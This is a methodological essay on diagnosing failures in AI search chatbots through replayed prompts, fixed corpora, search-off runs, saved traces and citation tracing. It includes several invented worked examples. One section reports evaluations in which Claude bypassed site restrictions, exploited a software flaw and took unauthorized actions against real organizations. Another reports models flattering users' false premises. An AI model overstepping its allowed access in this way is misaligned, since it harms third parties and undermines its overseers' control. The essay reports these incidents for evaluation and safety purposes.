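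Replaying an old prompt can isolate the effect of instructions if the right version is available. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper did this for Grok's public account on X. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the developer interface, using system prompts xAI had used on different dates. By the July 11 version, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, though answers on topics such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left. So instructions alone can change many answers, but they don't erase what the model learned in training. The method has a gap in this case because the published prompt history lacks at least one of the lines that xAI blamed for the July 8 failure.

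### When both explanations are true

The surname answer required both a web page or post linking Grok to Hitler and a model disposed to look itself up. The same search would presumably have found no such meme before July 8, and a model that answered "none" without searching would not have come across it even after that date. Retrieval and generation therefore both contributed to the answer.

The page did not necessarily contain a factual error that anyone could correct, either. Grok had called itself MechaHitler, so a meme about the name could be accurate and still mislead a model that was searching for its surname. The page was also partly a result of the earlier failure. According to xAI, bad instructions led to the replies of July 8, which led to the meme, which led Grok to give MechaHitler as its surname.

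The Musk searches also make it hard to separate retrieval failures from model failures. If retrieval means everything that decides which outside text reaches the model, it includes the queries, which the model writes. Two investigators could therefore agree on all the facts, yet one could call a search for Musk's posts a retrieval failure and the other a model failure. A more useful question is which change would have prevented the answer. Removing the meme or instructing the model not to search might have prevented the surname. Correcting a web page would not have helped with the Musk searches, because the posts really were his.

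xAI's remedy for the surname may not last, however. It tells the model to rely on what it already knows about itself, and a later model trained on web pages from July 2025 could have learned the meme without needing to search for it.

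## Testing the live product or a fixed copy of the web

The New York Times replayed Grok's old prompts through xAI's developer interface. This let its reporters choose the prompt, but they were not testing the account that people on X had seen. Anyone trying to reproduce a failure faces a similar choice between the product itself and a substitute that is easier to control.

### The case for the live product

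The developer interface is the obvious substitute for a product, and several recent studies have checked how well it works as one. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 shopping questions written by real users to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites. As soon as they captured each answer, they sent the same question to the matching developer interface, typically within a fifth of a second. On average, the website and the developer interface shared only 12.0% of the sites they displayed as sources for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs, the two answers had no site in common.

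Part of that gap is ordinary run-to-run variation. When the researchers repeated a question on the ChatGPT website a few hours later, the two answers shared 26.0% of their sites, so the right baseline for the 12.0% is 26.0%, not 100%. But some of the gap is systematic. Gemini's developer interface was 29.1 percentage points more likely than its website to display Reddit as a source, so an estimate based on that interface of how often Gemini's users get shopping advice from Reddit would be far too high.

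Such gaps also have causes other than search. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave seven systems the same questions from nine standard tests, with search turned off or, for Gemini, with an instruction not to use it. Scores were on average 3.4 points higher through the developer interface than through the chatbot. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was 19 points on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

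Wang and colleagues then tried to make the developer interface behave like the website by adding system prompts that were circulating online. This made its answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average absolute gap in accuracy between the two only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. The circulating prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, but a tester who wants to imitate the product usually has nothing better.

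Testers can't apply a single correction for the difference between a chatbot's website and its developer interface, because the direction of the difference varies between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots reinforce delusions, found that ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the developer interface, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website.

None of this explains why the two versions differ. Companies generally don't reveal which exact model is behind a website, so the two may differ partly because they use different models. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, argues for testing the product because users act on what it displays, but concedes that testing the product alone can't show whether the company's search layer or the model chose a source.

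Live testing has practical problems too. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the websites, and they warn that automated browsing may violate terms of service. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran 351 Google searches and could recover an AI Overview from only 134 of them.

A live test can still compare systems fairly. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions about the day's BBC News stories to six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They ran all six at the same time, so that each searched roughly the same web. Nobody can repeat the test, though, because the web has since changed. To check whether the multiple-choice format had inflated the scores, the researchers had to run both formats on a new day's questions in April. They describe the chatbots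 as production systems but list them by their developer-interface names, so even this live test may have missed what happens on the chatbots' websites.

### Four ways to hold the evidence still

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, make the opposing case. A live test can compare complete systems at one moment, they argue, but it mixes the model's ability with the search engine's and gives no way to pull them apart. Their solution is a fixed corpus, a saved set of documents that the system searches in place of the web. There are also cheaper ways to fix some of the evidence:

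| Method | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying a recorded trace | The recorded queries, results and page text | The model, its instructions, chance, and any query that isn't in the recording |
| A vendor's cached search mode | Little that a tester can verify, though the live internet is out of reach | The saved content, ranking, queries and model |
| Archived copies of the cited pages | The text of those pages | Whether search finds them, what else it finds, and how much of each page the model receives |
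| A fixed corpus | All the documents, and the search engine if the tester runs it | The queries, the model and chance |

Studying a recorded trace without rerunning the system keeps the most conditions constant. For example, in *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI models diagnose 1,243 failed searches from saved traces alone, so every model judged the same evidence. A tester can also give a model the recorded results and have it write a new answer. This is a good way to study generation, but it requires the exact text the original model received, which outsiders seldom have.

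OpenAI's *Web search* lists three modes for its developer interface: live, cached and disabled. Cached mode searches saved web content without accessing the live internet. The optional settings cover location, permitted websites and the amount of text the model receives, but not a date, so a tester can't request the web as it was on the day of a report or assume that next week's saved content will match this week's. Comparing cached and live results might still be useful. If a failure keeps appearing in cached mode but never in live mode on the same afternoon, an outdated copy of a page is a plausible cause.

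Anyone can archive the cited pages on the day of the report. In the boxing case, this would have preserved the satirical Facebook post. But in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT's developer interface listed an average of 37 pages from search per answer and cited about three. Saving only the cited pages would have missed most of the search results, including any accurate pages the model didn't use. A copy made a few days late may also contain a correction that wasn't there when the system read the page.

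### BrowseComp-Plus

Chen and colleagues' corpus is the best-known example of the fourth method. It is based on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers take a lot of searching to find. BrowseComp came with no documents, so systems had to use the live web. Chen and colleagues therefore had to work out which pages would support each answer.

Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question along with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. It failed on 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the pages, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest. The students marked the passages that justified each clue and labeled the documents that contained the final answer as "gold documents". After this check, 830 questions remained.

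A corpus of only helpful pages would make searching too easy, so the researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones. They sent those to Google through a commercial service and downloaded up to 100 results for each. After removing duplicates, they had 100,195 documents. The average question has 76 distractors and about six evidence documents, of which about three are gold.

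The tester runs the search engine locally and can swap it for another. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an old formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that matches texts by meaning. These are the shares of questions that four of the models answered correctly:

| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
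| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

All the tests use the same documents. Each row uses one model and each column uses one search engine, so apart from chance, differences within a row come from the search engine and differences within a column come from the model. The live web doesn't allow this kind of comparison.

When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents, it got 93.5% of the questions right, so most of its errors when searching came from missing evidence rather than faulty generation. But GPT-5, using the same search engine, found 79% of the evidence documents, while GPT-4.1 found 37%. GPT-5 ran about 22 searches per question, and GPT-4.1 ran about nine. Much of what looks like poor retrieval was therefore due to a model searching too little or writing worse queries.

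A fixed corpus also lets testers change one setting at a time. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two models a wrong hint, then let them search BrowseComp-Plus with either five or 20 results per search. The longer lists included 8.6 percentage points more of the gold documents, but accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. On the live web, a change in search rankings between the two sets of runs could have produced or hidden such a result.

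Two teams that report results on BrowseComp-Plus use the same documents, but they may not have run the same test, because their retrieval methods can be quite different. Chen and colleagues normally gave models only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each result. When they let GPT-4.1 open whole documents as well, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents that search the same corpus with terminal commands instead of a search index.

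The size of the corpus also matters. Chen and colleagues added millions of general web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million, and retested two of the weaker models. Qwen3-Embedding-8B still beat BM25, and they concluded that the smaller corpus was adequate. But when the model being tested was Qwen3-32B, the lead of Qwen3-Embedding-8B over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. A fixed corpus may show which set-up is ahead more reliably than it shows the size of the lead.

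A bigger limitation for someone investigating a reported failure is that Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to compare research agents. It can show that a type of model tends to ignore good evidence, but not why an AI Overview recommended putting glue on pizza. Explaining that would require a corpus of pages about pizza, saved before the news coverage began. But the method of collecting distractors would work well here too. A tester could reword the reported question in many ways, save all the results on the same day, and label the misleading pages.

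### When the model writes a new query

Keeping the evidence fixed is hardest when the system has to search again. In the case of the invented footbridge at Tarn Hollow, suppose the original system searched for "Tarn Hollow bridge" and found the April Fools' post, but in the rerun the model searches for "Tarn Hollow path closures". The recording has no results for that query, and nobody can now find out what the search engine would have returned on the original day.

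Runs with many searches are likely to depart from the recording often. If each query had a 95% chance of matching one in the recording, independently of the others, a run with 20 searches would have only a 36% chance of matching throughout (0.95 to the 20th power). Discarding the runs that depart from the recording will probably make the failure look more reproducible than it is, because the remaining runs are the ones that behaved most like the original.

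Testers have several ways to handle a missing query, and each distorts the test differently:

- **Reuse the recorded searches.** The tester ignores the new query and supplies the old results. There are no gaps, but the test no longer covers how the model searches. It couldn't show whether a new version of Grok still looks up Musk's opinions, since the old searches for them would be in every run.
- **Return nothing.** This is easy to repeat, but it creates an artificial data void. The model may conclude that no information exists, or answer from its training.
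- **Return the results of the most similar recorded query.** The run can continue, but the rule for judging similarity has become part of the search engine. A loose rule will steer the system back toward the original failure.
- **Send the new query to the live web.** The results are real but come from the wrong date. In the glue case, they would soon have included articles about the glue.
- **Search a saved collection locally.** This is the BrowseComp-Plus approach. Every query gets a response, and with the index and settings fixed, the same query should get the same response each time. But pages that nobody saved are still missing, and the ranking isn't the vendor's.

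Reusing the recorded searches is enough if the dispute is only about how the model reads its sources. If the queries might be to blame, the local collection is the best of these options, because its main weakness is missing pages, and a tester can save more of them. Some collections are already very large. *CORE* (2026) ran the BrowseComp-Plus questions on 553 million web documents. It also used a copy of English Wikipedia dated November 1, 2023, with about 6.1 million articles. A dated copy excludes later coverage of a failure, but Wikipedia is unlikely to include an old forum joke.

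Even a perfect collection of saved pages wouldn't include the product's ranking, hidden instructions or filters. So it makes sense to start with the live product, count how often the failure occurs, and save as much as possible while it still happens. The tester can then give the saved pages to a substitute system. If the substitute makes the same mistake, changing one thing at a time may reveal the cause. If it never does, the tester will learn little about the product from further experiments on the substitute.

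### The safety cost of live access

Rerunning a test on the live web is riskier when the system can do more than read. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report from October 9, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

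The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test of its hacking ability, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

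A developer can see the instructions and other text its model receives, so its live tests could be unusually informative. If developers test offline instead, more of the evidence about live behavior will have to come from outsiders, who see much less.

A test that its designers believe is closed may still be connected to the live web. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anyone using a fixed corpus should block outside connections and check the network logs. A leak could harm other people, and it would let current web pages into a test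 meant to use only saved ones.

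## Does the failure persist when search is turned off?

Turning search off and asking the same question again takes much less work than building a fixed corpus, and it shows what the model writes from its training and instructions alone. If the bad answer keeps appearing at the same rate, the model can evidently produce it without searching the web. If it stops, something about searching was necessary, which could be one particular page, the presence of retrieved text in general, or a side effect of having the tool.

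### Running the comparison

The tester should remove the search tool rather than ask the model not to use it. A model that still has the tool may search anyway, and the request itself changes the prompt. In OpenAI's API, leaving the tool out turns search off, and according to OpenAI, asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn it back on.

Other tools can let in outside text. In April 2026, Willison asked Claude Opus 4.7 to list its tools in Anthropic's chat product. The list included tools for sports data, places, images and past conversations. With web search off, a sports-data tool might still supply the result of a boxing match.

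Everything except search should stay the same, including the model version, the system prompt and the exact wording, because small additions can matter a lot. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, ended most of their prompts with a required answer line that allowed "cannot verify". In a check on GPT-5.6 Luna, that line lowered the rate at which the model endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points. The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a failure, and alternate live and search-off runs on the same day so that drift affects both equally.

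A few search-off runs are not enough to show that the failure depends on search. If the failure occurs in 35% of live runs, five search-off runs would all show no failure about 12% of the time (0.65 to the fifth power) even when search makes no difference. For 40 runs, the chance is about one in 30 million.

Search can also cause some failures while preventing many more, and an average hides the ones it causes. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models on 783 factual questions, first with search disabled and then with it enabled. All the answers predated the models' training cutoffs, so search wasn't strictly necessary. When search was enabled, Claude Haiku 4.5 used it for 681 of the questions. With search, 295 wrong answers became right and 33 right answers became wrong. A reported failure may be of the second kind. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, though, which is another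 reason to repeat each question.

If the failure persists with search off, the web may still have contributed to it. On August 8, 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, after Luna's training ended. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them, and confirmed that Chriss was CEO, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. A search-off run would probably produce the same mistake from memory, but it can't rule out that the outdated article was also enough to cause it.

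Some failures can't be tested by turning search off. Grok 4 could not have looked up Elon Musk's opinions without a search tool, so turning search off would have removed the symptom whatever its cause. That test could only have shown whether Grok's answers still matched his views. AI Overviews have no search-off setting, so a tester would have to use Gemini as a rather poor stand-in.

### Chatbots answering news questions without search

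The most detailed search-off results for commercial chatbots come from the BBC News test that Suzgun and colleagues ran on six chatbots in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions for each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), for a total of 2,100 questions. With search on, accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

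Three AI models then sorted the 1,497 errors among the 12,600 answers by cause, with the majority deciding:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful | 38.8% |
| The search found a page on the right topic with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was badly formatted | 9.2% |
| The model overrode what it had found | 8.2% |
| Other, including misreading the right page | 11.1% |

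The first two rows add up to 71.5%, which Suzgun and colleagues describe as retrieval failures. They point out that the model may still be at fault, because it writes the queries and chooses among the sources. Kale's results suggest that poor queries contribute to many of these failures. People examined samples of wrong answers from runs that had used search. They blamed a poor query for about 50–60% of the wrong answers on older facts, depending on the model, and for about 39–47% on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training.

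Suzgun and colleagues asked the same models the US and Canada questions again with web search disabled. Accuracy fell least for GPT-5, by 31 percentage points, and most for Grok 4, by 46. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 daily questions. Without search, the models still got 51–61% right, although the events came after their training cutoffs and guessing would score only 20%. They could often infer a plausible answer from training data about the people and places involved.

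A small drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies little on search. On the Hindi questions, GPT-5 lost only about 15 points, but it scored much worse on Hindi than on English even with search on, so its score had less room to fall.

Suzgun and colleagues also tested questions with false premises. Over four days, they changed one detail in each of 100 US and Canada questions and gave the altered questions to four models. One altered question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. and stated that he had died at 84, but his father was the one who had died. GPT-5 didn't point out the error. It answered with the father's name and cited pages about the son.

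| Model | Noticed the false premise | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Grok often found the right answer without pointing out the mistake, while Claude often spotted the mistake but still chose a wrong option. Suzgun and colleagues interpret the results as a kind of flattery through search, in which a model accepts the user's version of events and looks for material to fit it. That is plausible, but they report no runs of these questions with search turned off, and the models might accept the same premises just as often without it.

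### Wrong answers and harmful ones

Accuracy tests like this one show how much a system needs search to get facts right, but they provide much less evidence about whether search causes misbehavior. One question was about the average audience of the television drama *Dawson's Creek*, which the BBC article put at about six million. Grok averaged season figures from Wikipedia, got 4.95 million, and chose five million, which counted as an error. Nobody would report that answer as misbehavior. The multiple-choice format also leaves little room for the kinds of answer people do report, such as dangerous advice.

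Turning search off can make a system less accurate while also preventing some misbehavior. It made the chatbots much less accurate about the news, but it would probably have stopped a system from repeating a Reddit joke about glue, unless the system had learned the joke in training.

Studies that measure other qualities of an answer give mixed results. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with and without search on questions from real users. It found that search didn't consistently reduce problems such as flattery, missing warnings and advice unsafe for vulnerable people. Search didn't always improve accuracy either. Claude Sonnet 4.6's factuality score fell from 0.878 to 0.852 with search on. Amani and colleagues also got mixed results when they disabled search and reran prompts for which models had chosen to search. On a five-point scale, factuality fell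 from 3.50 to 2.81 for GPT-5.3-chat but rose from 3.29 to 3.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Kale found that the same Claude model answered short factual questions much better with search. The effect of search evidently depends on the question as well as the model, so a tester needs to use the reported prompt and not a general benchmark.

For harmful requests, adding documents can make a model less safe even when the documents are harmless. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with harmless ones.

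*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that refusals, bias and harmfulness all got worse when models were given retrieval, and attributed this mainly to the presence of retrieved text rather than to how accurate the retrieval was. If so, a harmful answer could disappear when search is turned off even if no retrieved page had suggested it.

More recent experiments suggest that the content of the documents matters more. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a set of documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random safe documents. Gemma-3-12B gave the correct harmful information 25.7% of the time with no documents, 74.9% with the answer available, 8.7% with documents on the same topic, and 2.0% with random ones. All five models were safest with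 the random documents, so extra text alone doesn't explain the harm. Two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-4-14B, still gave unsafe answers more often with documents on the same topic than with no documents, though the increase was slight for Phi.

Turning search off removes the suspect page along with all the other retrieved text, so it can't replace a test that removes only that page.

### A worked example

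The following case and its numbers are invented. A chatbot sometimes tells people to clean a Halden kettle by boiling bleach in it. The trace of the reported run points to a page on a household-tips forum, and someone saved all the documents from that run. A tester asks the original question 40 times under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Answers recommending bleach |
|---|---|
| Live search | 14 of 40 (35%) |
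| Search off | 0 of 40 |
| Original documents supplied | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| The same documents without the forum page | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Without search, the model rarely, if ever, recommends bleach. It did so in none of 40 runs, though a true rate of 5% would give the same result about 13% of the time. The forum page appears to be the source of the advice, because removing only that page nearly eliminates it (last two rows).

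The live rate is less than half the rate with the original documents, perhaps because live search doesn't always find the page. Let r be the share of live runs that retrieve it. Those runs should fail 75% of the time and the rest 2.5% of the time, so:

failure rate = r × 0.75 + (1 − r) × 0.025

Setting the failure rate to 0.35 gives r = (0.35 − 0.025) ÷ (0.75 − 0.025), or about 0.45. In other words, about 18 of the 40 live runs retrieved the page. With so few runs, the estimate is rough, and anything from about 0.2 to 0.7 would be reasonable. It also depends on several assumptions:

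- The page has the same effect in a live run as in the supplied set. This may be false if live search passes on only a snippet. With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the runs in which it searched, according to Walters and colleagues.
- Live runs that miss the page behave like the set without it. This fails if other pages repeat the bleach tip.
- The model and its instructions are the same in the live and supplied-document runs.
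- The runs are independent. If the search service stores one set of results and reuses it, 40 live runs may amount to a single draw from the rankings.

If the traces list the retrieved pages, the tester can check the estimate by counting the live runs that retrieved the forum page. Suppose there are 36 instead of 18. Then the page caused at most 14 of those 36 runs (39%) to fail, and the first assumption is probably wrong.

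The formula also shows why a failure that vanishes without search may still be partly caused by the model. The failure rate falls to about 10% if the vendor improves the ranking so that only 10% of runs retrieve the page. It also falls to about 10% if the vendor leaves the ranking alone but trains the model to repeat the page's advice in 20% of the runs that retrieve it, instead of 75%. The failure rate with search off is zero in both cases, so the vendor can't use it to choose between the two repairs.

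### What else changes when search goes away

Removing the search tool can change the model's instructions, because Anthropic's API builds a special system prompt from the definitions of the tools a developer supplies to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. The consumer apps have a similar problem. The core prompt published for current models in Anthropic's *System prompts* is the version for some chats with web search off, so it may not match what the model receives when search is on.

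Claude's API has a setting that keeps the tool definitions in the request but, according to Anthropic, prevents the model from using any tools. A tester can use it to partly control for the effect of removing the definitions. If the failure rate is the same with the tool blocked as with the tool removed, the missing definitions probably weren't important.

With search off, the model may also stop answering. Suzgun and colleagues quote a published Claude prompt that instructs the model to say when it can't know about recent events and to suggest turning on web search. Grok's prompt, by contrast, describes its knowledge as continuously updated, with no strict cutoff. Claude might therefore decline a question that Grok would answer confidently. The tester should count refusals separately. If 38 of the 40 search-off responses about the kettle were refusals, zero recommendations of bleach would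 mean very little, because only two responses would be actual answers.

Finally, a newer model may have learned about the incident in training. Luna's training data runs to February 16, 2026, and Willison says Claude Opus 4.7's knowledge is reliable up to January 2026. Both dates are later than the glue advice, Grok's "MechaHitler" replies and the boxing match. With search off, either model could repeat the original error from its training data, or avoid it because that data included articles making fun of it. Neither result would show what the original model would have done without search. If the vendor still offers the original model, it is the better one to test. Otherwise, the tester can ask the newer model about the incident in a separate search-off chat. If it describes the glue incident in detail, that suggests its answer about pizza is no longer a clean test. Even if it can't describe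 the incident, training may still have affected its answer.

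## What did the system search for, read and cite?

Rerunning a prompt with search turned off can show that a failure depends on the web, but finding the query or page that caused it requires a record of the original run. Willison could connect Grok's answers to Elon Musk largely because Grok displayed its search queries. Most products show less, and what they show may be impossible to recover a few days later.

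### What to save when a failure first appears

Many reports consist of a screenshot, which shows the answer and perhaps the last question, but usually not the earlier conversation, the searches or the link addresses. Screenshots are also easy to fake, as Google complained during the glue affair. Even a genuine screenshot of the boxing overview would have lacked the text of the satirical post, which an investigator needs most.

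Whoever sees the failure first should try to save the following:

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, as text | Even an added question mark can change the sources |
| Earlier turns, uploaded files and custom instructions | The model may have read them along with the prompt |
| Date, time and time zone | In the boxing case, true reports filled the web within hours |
| City, device and language | They can affect which pages the search returns |
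| Account type, subscription and saved memories | Memories can change the queries, and the subscription may determine the model |
| Product, mode and model label | AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models |
| Every search query | The queries show what the system was looking for |
| All the results in order, cited or not | The source of the error may have no citation |
| A dated copy of each page | The owner may correct or delete it |
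| The full answer as text, with its links | Citation tracing depends on the exact wording |

Investigators should save the search results and pages first, because the prompt and answer usually stay in the chat history. They should also note anything the product hides, such as its queries, so that a later reader can tell a hidden search from a run with no search.

Sending the same prompt through the developer interface and saving the trace is a better use of the first hour than asking the chatbot where it got the claim. The chatbot will write a new answer to that question and may run another search to produce it. The trace should have its own label because it comes from a different system from the chatbot.

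The record should also include the settings of any run made through a developer interface. Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for answers that use its search, in its documentation for Google Cloud customers, whereas Kale set the temperature to 0 to make tests easier to repeat. Either choice is defensible, but if someone reruns the prompt at the other setting, a different answer could come from the temperature as well as the later date.

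### What the vendors reveal

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all document what their developer interfaces return after a search. None of them returns the text the model read in a form that a tester can read:

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Search results | Addresses | Sources, with no clear list of unused results | Address, title and age of each |
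| Pages opened | Yes, for reasoning models | Not in the sample responses | A separate tool opens pages |
| Links from the answer to sources | Yes | Yes | Yes, with up to 150 characters quoted |
| Text the model read | No | No | Encrypted |

OpenAI records three kinds of action: running a search, opening a page and looking for something within a page. For the third, OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a technical reference for developers, lists a field for the words or pattern the model looked for. This field can suggest what the model missed. For example, a model that opened a long page about a bridge and looked only for "collapsed" may not have seen a later paragraph about the reopening.

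Testers must request OpenAI's full source list when they send the prompt, or they get only the citations. The list contains addresses but no extracts. It also includes live feeds that OpenAI uses for sports, weather and finance, under labels such as "oai-sports". If a false boxing result came from one of these feeds, a tester would have no page to archive.

OpenAI's tool for searching uploaded files is more open because it can return the text it retrieved, with a relevance score for each result. A tester could upload the saved pages and see which passages the tool retrieves. But file search ranks results in its own way, so those passages may not be the ones web search supplied.

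Google documents two response formats. In the older one, a sample answer about the 2024 European football championship comes with two search queries, two sources, and a record of which parts of the answer each source supports. The source links go through a Google domain, and the titles are only "aljazeera.com" and "uefa.com", so a tester should follow each link the same day and record where it leads. The newer format gives each page's own address and, in the sample, a short summary of the model's reasoning. It lists sources only as citations, so a page that the model retrieved but didn't cite doesn't appear in the response.

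The Google Cloud sample also includes the model version, the time and a response ID, all of which are worth saving. Its answer to a question about the weekend weather in Chicago has three sentences, the first of which has no link to a source. One of the two sources is Google's own weather lookup, whose contents will change by the next weekend. Google warns that source links may be missing altogether, for reasons such as low source relevance, so the system may have searched even if its answer has no links.

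Anthropic's encrypted page text is still worth keeping. When a developer continues a conversation and sends the saved blocks back, Anthropic decrypts them and restores the search results to Claude's context. In principle, a tester could use this to question Claude about the same text after the web page has changed. This may be the closest an outsider can get to the original evidence, although Claude's earlier answer would also be in the conversation and might influence the new one.

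Two of Anthropic's settings affect how useful the trace is. One drops some search results from the response to save space, so testers should leave it off. The other stops Claude from filtering results with code before reading them, which makes it clearer what Claude received but also changes the system under test.

Testers also need to save errors. If a search fails, perhaps because of a rate limit, Anthropic's interface still reports the request as a success and returns an error code in place of the results. A search that works but finds nothing returns an empty list. After a failed search, the model may answer from its training, and a tester who keeps only the final text would not know that the search had failed.

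### Tracing a claim to its source

Citation tracing means checking whether the claims in an answer came from the sources it cites and whether those sources support them. These are separate questions because a cited page can support a claim that the model took from somewhere else, or be the source of a claim it doesn't support.

Suppose one of the wrong answers about the invented bridge at Tarn Hollow was: "The bridge collapsed in 2019 when a brass band marched across it." It has one citation, to the parish council's page on footpaths. A tester could trace it like this:

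1. Split the sentence into separate claims. Here they are that the bridge collapsed, that it happened in 2019, and that a brass band was responsible.
2. Look up each claim in the saved copy of the cited page, and note whether the page supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
3. Search all the other retrieved pages for the same claims, especially the odd details. Many pages might contain "2019", but few will contain a brass band.
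4. Search the wider web for the odd details, to find out how many other pages share them.
5. Give each page one of four labels: used, cited, listed or absent.

A page counts as "used" if it was in the trace and the faulty claim matches it closely enough that the model probably took the claim from there. The tester should note separately whether the answer also cites it. A page is "cited" if the answer links to it but the claim doesn't appear to come from it. A page is "listed" if it was among the search results but has no citation and shows no sign of use. A page is "absent" if it isn't in the trace.

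| Page | What the tester finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| April Fools' post on a hiking forum | In the results, uncited, with the collapse, the year and the band | Used |
| Parish council's footpath page | Linked in the answer, with nothing about a collapse | Cited |
| Tourist board's page | In the results, uncited, and describes the bridge as open | Listed |
| Walking blog that copied the joke | Not in the trace | Absent |

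A complete trace is enough to assign three of these labels, but deciding that a source was "used" takes judgment. That judgment is strongest when the matching detail is rare. Here the blog contains the same detail, so if the trace were incomplete, the blog could equally have been the source. Publicity also weakens the judgment, because it puts the detail on more pages. In May 2024, an answer that mentioned an eighth of a cup of glue could be traced fairly clearly to one Reddit joke, but by June the detail could have come from any of several news articles.

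What a tester can conclude from a page's absence also depends on the vendor. With the newer Google format, a tester can't tell listed pages from absent ones. Even with OpenAI's source list, a missing page shows only that the search didn't return it under that address, since another site may have carried the same text.

A label of "used" still doesn't prove that the page caused the failure. Testing that takes a run with the page removed.

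### Why citations mislead in both directions

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is an early measurement of the problem. Human raters checked answers from four AI search systems and found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Seo and colleagues reported in 2026 that 30.6% of citations misrepresented the cited page, which suggests little improvement, though the systems and scoring were different.

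Three examples from Kale show how a real page can end up beside a claim it doesn't support:

- **The search left out the date.** The question was who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO", answered "Renata Avila" and cited the foundation's Wikipedia page. The right answer was Pavel Richter.
- **The page was too old.** Asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model named Samora Machel and cited a New York Times article from 1975. The query was fine, but an article from 1975 can't show who held office 21 years later.
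- **The model misread a good page.** Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model answered "Tokyo" and cited Wikipedia's list of host cities. Kale gives the same page as the reference for the correct answer, Paris.

A tester who only clicked the links would find a relevant page each time. In the first two cases, the page might appear to confirm the answer because it connects the right person with the right job. The tester has to check that the page supports the whole claim, including its date.

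The way a system attaches citations may also introduce errors. In Google Cloud's weather sample, the link for the temperatures has a "confidence score" of 0.87, while the two links for the chance of rain score 0.63 and 0.65. Google's page doesn't explain the scores, but the name suggests that the links are partly estimates of which source matches which words. If so, they are weaker evidence of where the model got the claim.

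A citation doesn't show that the model opened the page. Luna cited an article about PayPal's chief executive without opening it. It may have seen an extract, or it may have taken the name from its training data and cited a search result that seemed to fit.

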